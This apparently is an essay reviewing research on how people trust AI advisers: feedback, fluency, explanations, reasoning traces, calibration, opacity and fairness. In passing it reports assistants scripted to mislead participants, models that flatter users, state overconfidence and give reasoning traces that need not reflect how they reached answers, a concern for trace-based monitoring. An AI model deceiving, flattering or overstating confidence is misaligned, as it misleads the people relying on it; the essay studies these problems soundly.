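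Participants often judged the assistants more accurately in their ratings than in their choices. In the second experiment, they estimated that the assistant that had always been right made fewer errors than the others, but they followed all three equally. In the first, they rated the assistant that had always been wrong at only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but most still followed it on the last question. Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance helps explain this. A person with no idea of the answer may follow an adviser she distrusts, because her own guess is no better.

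Even people who knew that the assistant was often wrong could not tell why. In the first experiment, they thought it about as likely that the assistant had made honest mistakes as that somebody had instructed it to mislead them. Track records generally can't settle this, because four wrong answers look the same whether the cause is ignorance or bad intent, even though an ignorant assistant may do well on an easier question and one meant to mislead will not.

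### Human advisers compared with AI

In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant. Across all conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. A good record also made more difference for the AI. On the last question, people followed the AI 90% of the time after four correct answers and 55% after only two. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, too close to show any effect.

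This does not show that people prefer a machine's advice because it comes from a machine. Jones and colleagues did not tell participants what kind of adviser they had. Nearly everyone advised by the AI recognised it as one. People advised by a human were split almost evenly over whether their adviser was an AI, and those who thought it was were about as likely to follow the advice as those who did not. The human advisers were also ordinary participants, and a physics teacher might have done much better. About half the time, the human advisers had to argue against their own answer, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's.

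In the first conversation, before the AI had any record, 83% of people who disagreed with it changed their minds, compared with 50% of those who disagreed with a human adviser. After the AI had given four correct answers, the figure rose to 90%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and falls when people see evidence of errors. This fits their data on reliance, though the polls suggest that people express much less trust when asked about AI in general.

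### How far the experiments apply

The experiments were short and artificial. Each participant had five brief conversations in one session, whereas regular users have hundreds over months. The first three experiments used students at a single American university. The fourth used older adults from around the country, but all of them received feedback, so it didn't test whether such adults also fail to adjust without it. Participants earned no money for correct answers. If they had had something to lose, they might have checked the arguments more carefully or deferred to the assistant even more.

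An assistant that is always wrong is also unrealistic, as is one that tries to persuade people of false answers. Real chatbots are mostly right and make occasional mistakes, and four outcomes are far too few to distinguish a system that is right 95 times in 100 from one that is right 85 times. But an assistant that is always wrong should have been the easiest to detect, so if people without feedback cannot tell it from one that is always right, they are unlikely to notice a ten-point difference in accuracy.

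Earlier studies of human advisers found that people could sometimes judge the quality of advice without feedback. In one, participants guessed the dates of historical events and received someone else's estimate. Someone who knows roughly when the US Constitution was signed will distrust an adviser who says 1450. People choosing between two answers have no such clue, and a language model can supply a plausible argument for either. People may therefore do better with AI when they ask for numbers they can roughly check.

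### What everyday use lacks

These experiments suggest that trust can follow reliability when people learn the outcome soon, can connect it to the advice, and see enough outcomes to notice a pattern. Chatbot users may meet none of these conditions. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial, dietary or career advice can take years to appear, and that questions about history, relationships or politics may never get a decisive answer.

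Even a quick outcome can be hard to interpret. Suppose an AI rewrites a woman's job application and doubles her chance of an interview from 1 in 50 to 1 in 25. She will probably still be rejected, and may blame the AI for excellent advice. If the AI had halved her chance instead, she would probably have seen the same result, and so would have had no more reason to complain.

An organisation can supply some of the missing feedback. A clinic could ask its doctors to diagnose old cases with the help of an AI and then show them what each patient turned out to have. This would work best if the cases resembled those the doctors normally see and included some that the AI gets wrong. A doctor who saw only its successes would learn to follow it even where it fails.

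People who use the same model for different tasks should also differ in how closely their trust matches its performance. A programmer who asks for a short piece of code can often run it within a minute and see whether it works. A tourist who asks for a translation into a language she can't read may get no feedback except a waiter's puzzled look, and someone who asks whether a mole is harmless may not find out for years.

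## Why do fluent answers and explanations win trust they have not earned?

A chatbot user who never finds out whether an answer was right has to judge it by how it reads. This is risky, because students in Jones and colleagues' experiments who got no feedback followed a persuasive assistant about equally often regardless of its record. Readers take clear prose, length, confidence and warmth as signs of a competent and honest writer, which works fairly well for people but much less well for language models.

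### A machine that explains itself

The ECG model outputs probabilities without reasons, so a doctor who uses it knows she cannot follow its reasoning. A chatbot that recommends a heart scan will also give reasons, in several well-organised sentences. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that such an explanation gives reasons why the answer is correct, which may not be why the model produced it. A model might choose option C in a quiz because C was right in the last three questions, then support C with a paragraph of sound physics that doesn't show the reader this pattern.

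An opaque system can therefore seem transparent. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how the language model GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Their average confidence was 4.38 out of 5 with the model's explanations and 3.21 without them, but their accuracy was nearly the same, at 63% and 61%. The sample was small, but explanations that revealed much about how GPT-4 worked should have made people clearly better at predicting its answers.

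### Cues that work better for people

We judge what other people know from small samples of what they say and do. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*, an article about research by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, gives the example of a friend who is fussy about grammar. We assume she is also good at constructing sentences, though we have never asked her. The researchers argue that people form beliefs about language models in the same way.

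Clear writing is a useful sign that a person understands the subject, because few people can write clearly about something they don't understand. A language model can write as clearly about an invented court case as about a real one. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions lawyers who filed a brief with six invented cases from a language model. Lawyers read cases for a living, so presumably nothing in the wording gave these away.

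Polish alone does not guarantee trust, however. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 readers with expertise in machine learning to rate research abstracts. The readers could not reliably tell which ones a language model had written. Yet they gave the lowest ratings to abstracts the model had written from scratch and the highest to human abstracts it had edited. The same model had worked on both kinds, so the difference probably lay in the content, which experts can judge. Most people who ask a chatbot about tax or a medical problem lack that expertise.

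A long answer is evidence that a person knows the subject, because it takes knowledge and effort to keep going. Someone who can talk for ten minutes about the causes of a war probably knows more than someone who runs out of things to say after one. But a language model can produce a thousand words on any subject as easily as ten, and its developer can change how much it writes with a one-line instruction.

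A person who is often certain and wrong loses credibility, so a careful adviser says "I'm certain" only when she is. A language model doesn't face that penalty within a conversation, and its training may reward overconfidence, because developers adjust models using people's ratings of competing answers and the raters may prefer confident ones. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. That gap is modest, but their confidence also varied less than their accuracy between easy and hard questions, so users got too little warning about the hard ones.

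Warmth suggests that someone cares about our interests, which Lee and See would count as evidence about purpose. A doctor who asks how you have been sleeping is paying attention and may notice something important. A chatbot can ask the same question because its training favoured friendly replies, and its replies will be just as friendly when its advice is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that emotional attachment to a chatbot also makes people rely on it more for practical tasks, but they say this needs more research.

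Flattery is persuasive partly because it resembles a second opinion. Suppose you and a friend each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80 times in 100, and your errors are unrelated. When you agree, you are right about 94 times in 100, so her agreement should reassure you. If she agrees with whatever you say, you are still right only 80 times in 100. Language models tend to agree with users too readily, and Ibrahim and colleagues warn that this reinforces what people already believe and discourages them from checking it.

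### The gap between a model's confidence and its readers'

A language model's internal probabilities indicate its accuracy better than its prose does. When it answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns each option a probability, which users normally don't see. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) treated the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. They then asked people who saw only the question and the model's written explanation how likely the answer was to be correct.

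In the first experiment, 122 people judged explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o. When a correct answer was compared with a wrong one, the models' internal confidence was higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time, while readers' confidence was higher for it only 59% or 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may explain some of this. The researchers picked them to cover a wide range of model confidence, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% right, and someone who expected its usual performance would have guessed too high. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

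A second experiment with 179 people varied the length of the explanations. Long ones from GPT-3.5 typically had 115 words, short ones had 34, and the shortest replies gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, in about nine words. Longer replies made people more confident that the answer was correct, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54 with long explanations and 57 with the shortest replies.

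These readers had little expertise in the subjects, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable did no better. The models are also several years old, and a current model might write explanations that reveal more. Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the prose sounds surer than the model's probabilities. One is that the people who rate answers during training prefer long, detailed explanations. The other is that once a model has chosen an answer, it writes text that fits it, much as people convince themselves that a choice they have already made was right.

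### Do reasoning traces show how a model reasons?

Many newer models write a long intermediate text, known as a reasoning trace, before they answer. Researchers call a trace faithful if it describes how the model reached its answer, and readers are tempted to assume that it does.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites research that found reasoning models are not always faithful to their traces. Other studies it cites found only a loose connection between whether a trace is correct and whether the answer is. Writing a trace may therefore improve a model's answers without describing how it reaches them. Developers read traces to monitor their models, but the public often cannot read them, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries instead.

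To test how traces affect trust, Palod and colleagues showed each of 125 high-school graduates eight answers that the model DeepSeek R1 had given to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong. The participants had studied the subjects but could rarely solve the problems. They earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right. Some saw only the answer, while others also saw the trace, a summary of the trace, arguments for the answer, or arguments for and against the answer.

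| What came with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Share of accepted answers that were wrong ("false trust") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues' results do not support their description of traces and one-sided arguments in the abstract as "persuasive but not informative", or their claim in the introduction that these increased false trust. By their own measure, false trust was highest when people saw no explanation at all. They attribute that to the participants' limited knowledge, but they assigned people to groups at random, so the other groups should have known just as little. Traces raised acceptance of correct answers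 by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged, so people did learn something from them. Only the one-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers, and only by about four points.

Each group of 25 people made about 100 judgements of wrong answers in total, so differences of four or even seven points could easily be due to chance. The main text reports no significance tests. The 15-point rise is less likely to be due to chance. The paper gives two versions of the acceptance rates for correct answers, which differ by up to 1.4 points.

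In 83% of cases, participants said the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the traces. But a different model wrote those arguments after DeepSeek R1 had answered, so they could not have described how R1 reached its answer. Participants seem to have confused a good argument that the answer was right with an account of how the AI reached it.

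### Mistakes that readers miss

An explanation should at least help a careful reader catch bad reasoning. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested this with 800 online workers. Each read one AI judgement about whether the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable, with step-by-step reasons. The researchers either left the reasons intact or introduced an error, then asked whether the reasoning contained one. Readers reported an error in 69% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 16% of the intact explanations, so some of their correct answers about missing steps were probably lucky guesses. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in the explanations that AI models produced on their own.

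Park and colleagues also varied the tone. Compared with neutral wording, words such as "definitely" and "obvious" reduced readers' odds of reporting an error by almost 40%, but did not change how much people said they trusted the system. A survey of trust alone would therefore not have detected the effect.

Steyvers and colleagues, by contrast, found that confident wording strongly affected how likely people thought an answer was to be correct. The findings may differ because the questions did. Most people have a view on a moral question but few have one on a physics exam question, and in the study by Park and colleagues, trust closely followed whether readers agreed with the verdict. Park and colleagues conclude that users often equate trust with agreement regardless of flaws in the reasoning. This slightly overstates their result, because average trust fell from 3.2 to 2.2 on a seven-point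 scale when an explanation contained an invented detail.

### Fluent advice about health

Fluency could do the most harm in health advice, where errors can be serious. In *Between Knowledge and Care*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied how 21 people with type 2 diabetes in northern China used chatbots, and asked seven doctors to rate answers from four AI models. The models did well on facts and lifestyle but poorly on medication. Chen and colleagues call it a "fluency illusion" when polished language suggests a medical authority that the content does not support. If a chatbot explains insulin doses as smoothly as it explains vegetables, the patient gets no warning that its advice has become less reliable and riskier to follow.

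This is better evidence that the problem exists than of its size, because the study did not compare the same advice in polished and clumsy wording. *Between Knowledge and Care* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with the same main title, describes the same 21 patients and seven doctors, so it adds no independent support.

The patients were also less easily impressed than the term suggests. They rated chatbots 9.1 out of 10 for convenience but 5.1 for psychological support, and called the replies to their worries robotic, so warmth is unlikely to have been the main attraction. Many used chatbots to prepare questions for an appointment, and one said that if the chatbot and the doctor disagreed, "I will always follow the doctor." That rule is sensible for people who can see a doctor, but those who cannot get an appointment may never hear a doctor's opinion.

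### Making a model say how sure it is

The obvious remedy for unearned confidence is to make the wording match the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues varied whether explanations began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", then picked out the cases where the wording happened to match. In those cases, readers estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

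However, the participants' own answers did not improve. When they rejected the model's answer, their own was right 33% of the time, while the model's was right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer may be wrong helps only if you have a better source, such as a textbook or a doctor, and these participants had neither.

The remedy also needs a model whose confidence is accurate. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models' confidence in an answer was better calibrated when the answer appeared to come from the user than when it appeared to be their own. This makes flattery less likely to be the main source of the overconfidence, because a flattering model would be more confident in the user's answers. Having the model assess its own answer as though a user had proposed it may be an easy way to improve calibration.

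Another approach is to highlight the words the model is uncertain about. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested this on questions from the American law-school entrance test, using advice that was wrong half the time. Highlighting reduced how often people followed bad advice from 56% to 38%, but it also reduced how often they followed good advice from 66% to 52%, though this second change could be due to chance. In another task that involved estimating quantities, highlighting significantly reduced how often people fully adopted good advice.

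A plain disclaimer that stayed on the screen worked better on the law-school questions. With it, people followed bad advice 44% of the time and good advice 71% of the time. In the estimation task, the disclaimer did not clearly improve the balance between the two. Users rated the highlighted version lower than ordinary advice, so a company that chose features by customer satisfaction would probably drop it, even if it prevented errors.

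### Links and arguments against

Links to sources let readers check an answer. Kim and colleagues gave 308 people difficult trivia questions with answers from an invented chatbot called Theta, and half of the answers were wrong. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to look more plausible than its correct ones.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
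|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased people's agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. People answered correctly about 45% of the time with neither, 48% with an explanation and 53% with sources. Adding an explanation to the sources lowered this slightly, to about 52%.

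Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When answers were wrong, the benefit presumably came from the minority who did click. But some participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, which could be dangerous if the links were worse. The experiment's links were real and mostly accurate, but Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI search engines frequently gave inaccurate sources.

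Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves. When asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta said yes, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which would make Brazil's share about half. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that had self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. Even 70% is high for answers that their explanations showed to be wrong. The researchers had not planned the contradictions, which appeared in only three explanations, so those questions may have been easier for other reasons.

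Giving arguments on both sides also looks promising. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, 59.1% of the answers people accepted after reading both sides were correct, the highest share in any group, compared with 53.3% for people who saw no explanation. Those who read both sides accepted more of the correct answers and fewer of the wrong ones, but each difference was only about seven percentage points, which is weak evidence in groups of 25. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), however, found no evidence that the kind of explanation made much difference to how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

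The experiments on highlighting, sources and two-sided arguments all used an AI that was wrong half the time, which favours any remedy that makes people more suspicious. The estimates for highlighting on the law-school questions imply that, in 100 cases where a user and an AI disagree, highlighting would prevent nine mistakes and cause seven if the AI's advice were good in 50 of them. If the advice were good in 90, highlighting would prevent about two mistakes and cause about thirteen.

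## Is reliability the right basis for trust?

The usefulness of highlighting a chatbot's doubtful words depends on how often the chatbot is right. Judging the highlights this way assumes that trust should follow reliability. Some philosophers defend that norm, while others think it leaves out motives, fairness and the reasons behind a decision.

### Well-placed trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009) that polls about trust tell us little. In a 2007 poll, 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. These figures describe attitudes to a whole profession, but a patient needs to know whether her own doctor deserves trust. People can misplace both trust and distrust. Investors trusted Bernard Madoff, who stole their money, and some parents so distrusted the vaccine against measles,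 mumps and rubella that they risked measles instead. Other people's trust is not much of a guide either, and O'Neill rejects the advertiser's claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit can't be wrong.

The goal should therefore be well-placed trust, not more trust. In a TEDx talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill said, "Intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim." By this standard, we couldn't judge a campaign that doubled the number of people who trust a chatbot without knowing how often the chatbot was right.

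This is close to the idea of calibrated trust, but O'Neill thinks we need to judge honesty, competence and motivation as well as reliability, using evidence that a non-expert can assess. Few patients understand the long consent forms that doctors give them, and O'Neill suspects that a simplified, honest account would earn more trust. A company that published every number inside its AI model would be open in the same unhelpful way.

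### Justified belief without insight

Durán and Formanek (2018) argue in *Grounds for trust* that people can be justified in believing a computer's result even if nobody can follow how the computer reached it. They wrote about computer simulations, which involve too many steps for a person to check. They built on Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, one good cup of espresso could be luck, but if a reliable machine made it, the next cup will probably be good too.

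Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism. If a person's belief in a result comes from a reliable simulation, the belief is justified, even if she cannot survey the steps that led to it. They describe four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
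- Robustness analysis looks for results that differently built models share. One team compared two simulations of a flu-like epidemic, one that represented individual Italians and one built on travel between areas.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful uses shows which methods have worked.
- Expert knowledge also counts, though Durán and Formanek think it is rather weak by itself, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

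Goldman's theory does not require the believer to know that the process behind a belief is reliable. A man might believe a chatbot that is right 95% of the time only because it sounds confident. The theory would count his belief as justified because its source is reliable, even though he would have believed a chatbot that was right half the time just as readily. Durán and Formanek require more, at least of scientists, who must be able to give reasons for thinking their methods are reliable. The norm for trust in AI should include the same requirement, because people whose trust matches a system's reliability only by luck will not adjust their trust when that reliability changes.

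The addition leads to a regress. If a scientist validates a simulation against measurements, she needs reasons to think the measurements are reliable, then reasons to think those reasons are sound. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends. Transparency would not end it either, because someone who follows every step of a calculation still relies on her own memory and arithmetic, which she can't test without using them.

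### When a high score is not enough

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and argues that a high score does not make an algorithm reliable. His example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016, using about 1,850 identity photos, to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. Durán reports that it was right about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the network had found some real pattern in the original photos. Durán still thinks its output could not justify believing that a man is a criminal. What counts as crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to any body of knowledge about them.

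We can reach the same verdict while keeping reliability as the standard. The 95% is the measure that Otabor and colleagues used for the ECG model, so the network scored a random criminal above a random non-criminal about 95 times in 100. About 40% of the faces in the set belonged to criminals. If only 1% of a city's 10,000 residents were criminals, even a classifier that labelled 95% of each group correctly would flag 495 innocent people and 95 criminals, so 84% of the people it flagged would be innocent.

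The photos may also have differed in ways that had nothing to do with faces. If the criminals' pictures came from police files and the rest from company websites, a network could score well by recognising the type of photo. The test measured how well the network sorted one collection of pictures, not how well it could find criminals. Scientific knowledge gives us reason to suspect the score before anyone runs a better test.

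Durán counts such knowledge as one kind of reliability indicator, alongside technical performance and the debate and replication through which communities accept or reject an algorithm. He does not say how to weigh them when they conflict. For example, a hospital could not use his theory to decide whether to use a new system that had excellent test scores but little support from specialists.

Durán also warns that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. He says Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, was successful in the United States, though he adds that many of IBM's claims about it were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best judgement. Those doctors may not always have been right, but a patient in Seoul had little reason to rely on the system's record in the United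 States.

### What a check is worth

Reliability also tells a user when an answer is worth checking. Take a firm that uses an AI to fill in customs forms. The AI gets 95% of forms right, an error costs the firm $1,000, and an employee can find and correct any error by spending $20 worth of her time on the form. If nobody checks, the average loss per form is 5% of $1,000, or $50. Checking costs $20, so the firm should check. The general rule is to check when:

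cost of a check < (1 − reliability) × cost of an error

If an equally accurate AI's workings are hidden, the employee can no longer glance through its steps and has to work out the answer again from the original documents, which costs $60. Using the AI unchecked still costs $50 on average, so it is now cheaper not to check. The firm will rely on this AI more, even though it is no more reliable and nobody necessarily trusts it more. A researcher who counted only how often the staff checked might wrongly conclude that opacity had increased their trust.

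The firm could also do without the AI. If an employee can fill in the form by hand for $45, including the average cost of her own mistakes, the choices look like this:

| Option | Average cost, workings visible | Average cost, workings hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Use the AI and check | $20 | $60 |
| Use the AI without checking | $50 | $50 |
| Fill in the form by hand | $45 | $45 |

The firm's best choice costs $20 a form if it can see the AI's workings. If the workings are hidden, the firm does best to abandon the AI and fill in the form by hand, which costs $45. Opacity therefore costs the firm $25 a form, even though both systems make the same number of mistakes. If filling in the form by hand cost $55, the firm would use the opaque AI unchecked and accept the errors.

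Opacity makes an AI's work more expensive to check, so skipping the check saves money at a lower level of reliability. When a check costs $20, the AI must be right more than 98% of the time before the firm saves money by skipping it. When a check costs $60, the threshold falls to 94%. This difference wouldn't matter if the AI were right 99% of the time, because using it unchecked would lose only $10 a form, which is cheaper than every other option whether or not anyone can follow the AI's reasoning.

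### Is opacity a sign of reliability?

Opacity could be a good reason for trust if reliable systems were opaque more often than unreliable ones. Suppose 60% of reliable systems are opaque, compared with 40% of unreliable ones. Someone who thinks a system is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, and then learns that it is opaque, should put the odds that it is reliable at 60 to 40, a 60% chance.

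A test is far more informative. Let "reliable" mean right 95% of the time and "unreliable" mean right 80% of the time, and imagine that the system gets 98 of 100 test questions right. To compare the two possibilities, we divide the probability of that result from a reliable system by its probability from an unreliable one:

(0.95⁹⁸ × 0.05²) ÷ (0.80⁹⁸ × 0.20²) ≈ 1.3 million

A score of 98 out of 100 favours 95% reliability over 80% by about 1.3 million to one, provided the questions are independent and representative of real use, which they may not be. The same score favours 95% over 90% by only about 50 to one, because those rates are closer together. Even three correct answers out of three are stronger evidence than opacity. They favour 95% over 80% by about 1.7 to one, compared with 1.5 to one from learning that the system is opaque.

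Opacity would also lose its value as a sign of reliability if people started to rely on it. A company with a poor product can easily keep its workings secret, and would have good reason to if customers took secrecy as a mark of quality. Once 60% of unreliable systems were opaque too, opacity would provide no evidence either way. The company would find it much harder to fake 98 correct answers to questions that somebody else had chosen.

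### Does accuracy require opacity?

The idea that the best systems tend to be opaque comes from the widespread assumption that a model becomes more accurate only by becoming harder for people to interpret. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputed this in a 2019 article, *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*. She argued that when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as a person's age or income, a carefully built interpretable model is often about as accurate as an opaque one.

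One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that some US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. A short list of rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS.

Rudin also objects to the usual compromise, which is to keep the opaque model and add a second program to explain its outputs. If the explanations matched the model perfectly, the second program could replace it; otherwise, some of them are wrong. For instance, the program might give a defendant's age as the reason when the model had relied on ethnicity, because the two are correlated in the records.

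Rudin's argument is easiest to accept for data in tables. No short list of rules can write prose as a language model does, and finding heart disease in ten seconds of ECG signal is probably more like writing prose than like counting previous convictions. Her argument also doesn't show that an interpretable model is always as accurate as an opaque one. But it does mean that developers who claim to need an opaque model should first have seriously tried to build an interpretable one.

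Even where the trade-off is real, the more accurate system is not always the better choice. In the customs example, the opaque AI is right 95% of the time, but the firm's cheapest option is to fill in the forms by hand for $45 each. An interpretable AI that was right only 90% of the time would cost $20 a form, because the employee's quick check would catch the extra errors. Accuracy matters more when nobody has time to check, as with the brakes of a self-driving car.

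The citizens' juries chose between accurate systems and explainable ones, but courts may be able to avoid that choice in criminal justice, where much of the data is of the kind Rudin describes.

### Motives and accountability

Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, argues that we should trust someone only if we have good reason to believe both that they are competent and that they will act on our behalf. He imagines a broker who knowingly invests in coal for a client committed to fighting climate change. The broker betrays her client even if she earns him an excellent return. To judge whether someone will act on our behalf, we need some insight into how and why they act. We can *rely* on a barista without that insight, since all we want from her is the right coffee.

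On this view, an excellent record is not enough to justify trusting an opaque AI. Von Eschenbach's example is Deep Patient, a neural network that learned from the medical records of 700,000 patients. It predicted diseases better than simpler algorithms or people, but its developers could not say how. He thinks we could judge such a system reliable, but that trusting it would be inappropriate without evidence that it works in a way consistent with our interests.

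The broker's failure was partly one of reliability, because her task was to earn her client a good return without investing in coal, and she didn't. Lee and See define trust in terms of the goals of the person who trusts, so accuracy at some other goal isn't enough under their definition either. But motives still matter in situations that past tests can't cover. A company can change its chatbot next month, or let advertisers pay for recommendations, and users couldn't predict either change from the chatbot's record.

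In his 2023 essay *AI and Trust*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier fears that people will think of AI systems as friends when they are really services, run by companies whose interests may conflict with those of their users. For example, if the customs firm pays for the checks but its customers pay for the errors, the firm saves money by never checking, however unreliable the AI is.

Von Eschenbach proposes asking whether we can trust the whole "socio-technical system", which includes the AI and the people and organisations around it. A patient trusts her doctor, who trusts a technician, who presumably understands explanations of the AI's decisions. This weakens his case for transparency, because the patient trusts the whole system without seeing inside the AI. The technician may not be able to see inside it either, in which case the best evidence the technician can offer the doctor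 is how the AI performed in tests.

Koskinen (2023) argues in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that we can't trust an AI at all. Trust, unlike reliance, can be betrayed, so in her view we can trust only those who can take responsibility for what they do. Scientists cannot repeat all of each other's work, so they have to trust each other to be honest and careful. They can also depend on a complicated instrument, as long as somebody they trust understands it and answers for it. Nobody fully understands how an opaque AI reaches its results, so Koskinen calls scientists' reliance on it blind. She doubts that accounts like Durán and Formanek's fit easily with the role that trust between people plays in science.

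"Blind" is too strong a word for trust in a well-tested system. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and those who had followed its effects in patients were not prescribing blindly. Someone can take responsibility for a drug or an AI by testing it properly, reporting the failures and compensating the people it harms. Koskinen is right that the AI cannot do any of this itself. We could call our attitude to the AI trust, as Lee and See would, or only reliance, but the choice of word matters less than whether some person or organisation is answerable for the AI.

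### Errors that fall on one group

A high average accuracy can hide poor results for a minority. For example, a system might make 1,000 decisions, 900 about members of a majority group and 100 about members of a minority. If it is right for 97% of the majority and 77% of the minority, it makes 27 errors in the first group and 23 in the second. It is right 95% of the time overall, yet a member of the minority is almost eight times as likely to suffer an error.

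COMPAS is the best-known case of this concern. Von Eschenbach cites an analysis in which the news organisation ProPublica found that the program was much more likely to wrongly rate defendants as high-risk if they were black, and more likely to wrongly rate them as low-risk if they were white. He notes that later researchers questioned the conclusion about racial bias but raised other serious concerns about the program.

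Defenders of reliability can reply that it always refers to a stated task under stated conditions, so a careful tester should report each group and each kind of error separately. That deals with the misleading average. However, it does not settle which kinds of error ought to be equal, and sometimes they cannot all be. Consider a program that flags defendants as likely to reoffend:

| | Group A | Group B |
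|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged | 48 | 16 |
| Flagged and will reoffend | 36 | 12 |
| Flagged but will not reoffend | 12 | 4 |

In both groups, 75% of the people flagged will reoffend, so a flag is equally accurate for each. But among those who will not reoffend, the program wrongly flags 12 of 50 people in group A (24%) and only 4 of 80 in group B (5%). A judge may care most that a flag means the same thing for everyone, while a defendant in group A who will not reoffend may care most about his higher risk of being wrongly flagged. Their disagreement is about what fairness requires, so more accurate measurement would not resolve it.

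### Reasons that people can contest

In 2013, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent and received a six-year sentence, partly because an algorithm had rated him at high risk of reoffending. According to Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner's *The Human Black-Box* (2022), he appealed because the company that made the algorithm kept it secret, which prevented anyone from understanding the rating. Evidence that the algorithm was highly accurate would not have answered his complaint. If an algorithm is right about 95 defendants in 100, the other five still need a way to show that it is wrong about them. Von Eschenbach makes the same objection to secret algorithms in general, whose results he calls "difficult, if not impossible, to dispute or appeal".

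A person can contest a decision without knowing everything about how the system works. Von Eschenbach asks only for the reasons behind the particular decision, just as a patient may want to know why her doctor recommends a drug without studying its chemistry. A defendant may not need even those reasons. If the program's file lists four previous convictions and he has only one, he can correct it without knowing how the program weighs convictions, as long as he can see the file and a judge is free to disregard the score.

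If the facts are right but the program weighs them badly, a defendant needs to know how it weighs them, even if the program is highly accurate on average. A short list of rules can apparently predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, so a court has little excuse for using a program that nobody can explain to the defendant.

People may also be owed reasons as a matter of respect, even when no appeal would succeed. This argument is more about how courts and other powerful institutions should treat people than about when to trust a prediction. A defendant might be sure that his rating is accurate and still object that nobody will tell him what it is based on.

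### Are people any less opaque?

Like an opaque AI system, a judge cannot fully show a defendant how she reached his sentence. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent human decisions can be. Hill rejects this argument in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, where he sets out its two premises: opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones, and if that is so, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.

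Bonezzi and colleagues found that people overestimate how well they understand human decisions. In three experiments with about 400 people each, all recruited online, the researchers asked participants how well they understood a judge assessing a prisoner for parole, a recruiter watching video interviews or a radiologist reading scans, or an algorithm doing the same job. Some participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 straight away, while others first had to explain in detail how the decision-maker worked.

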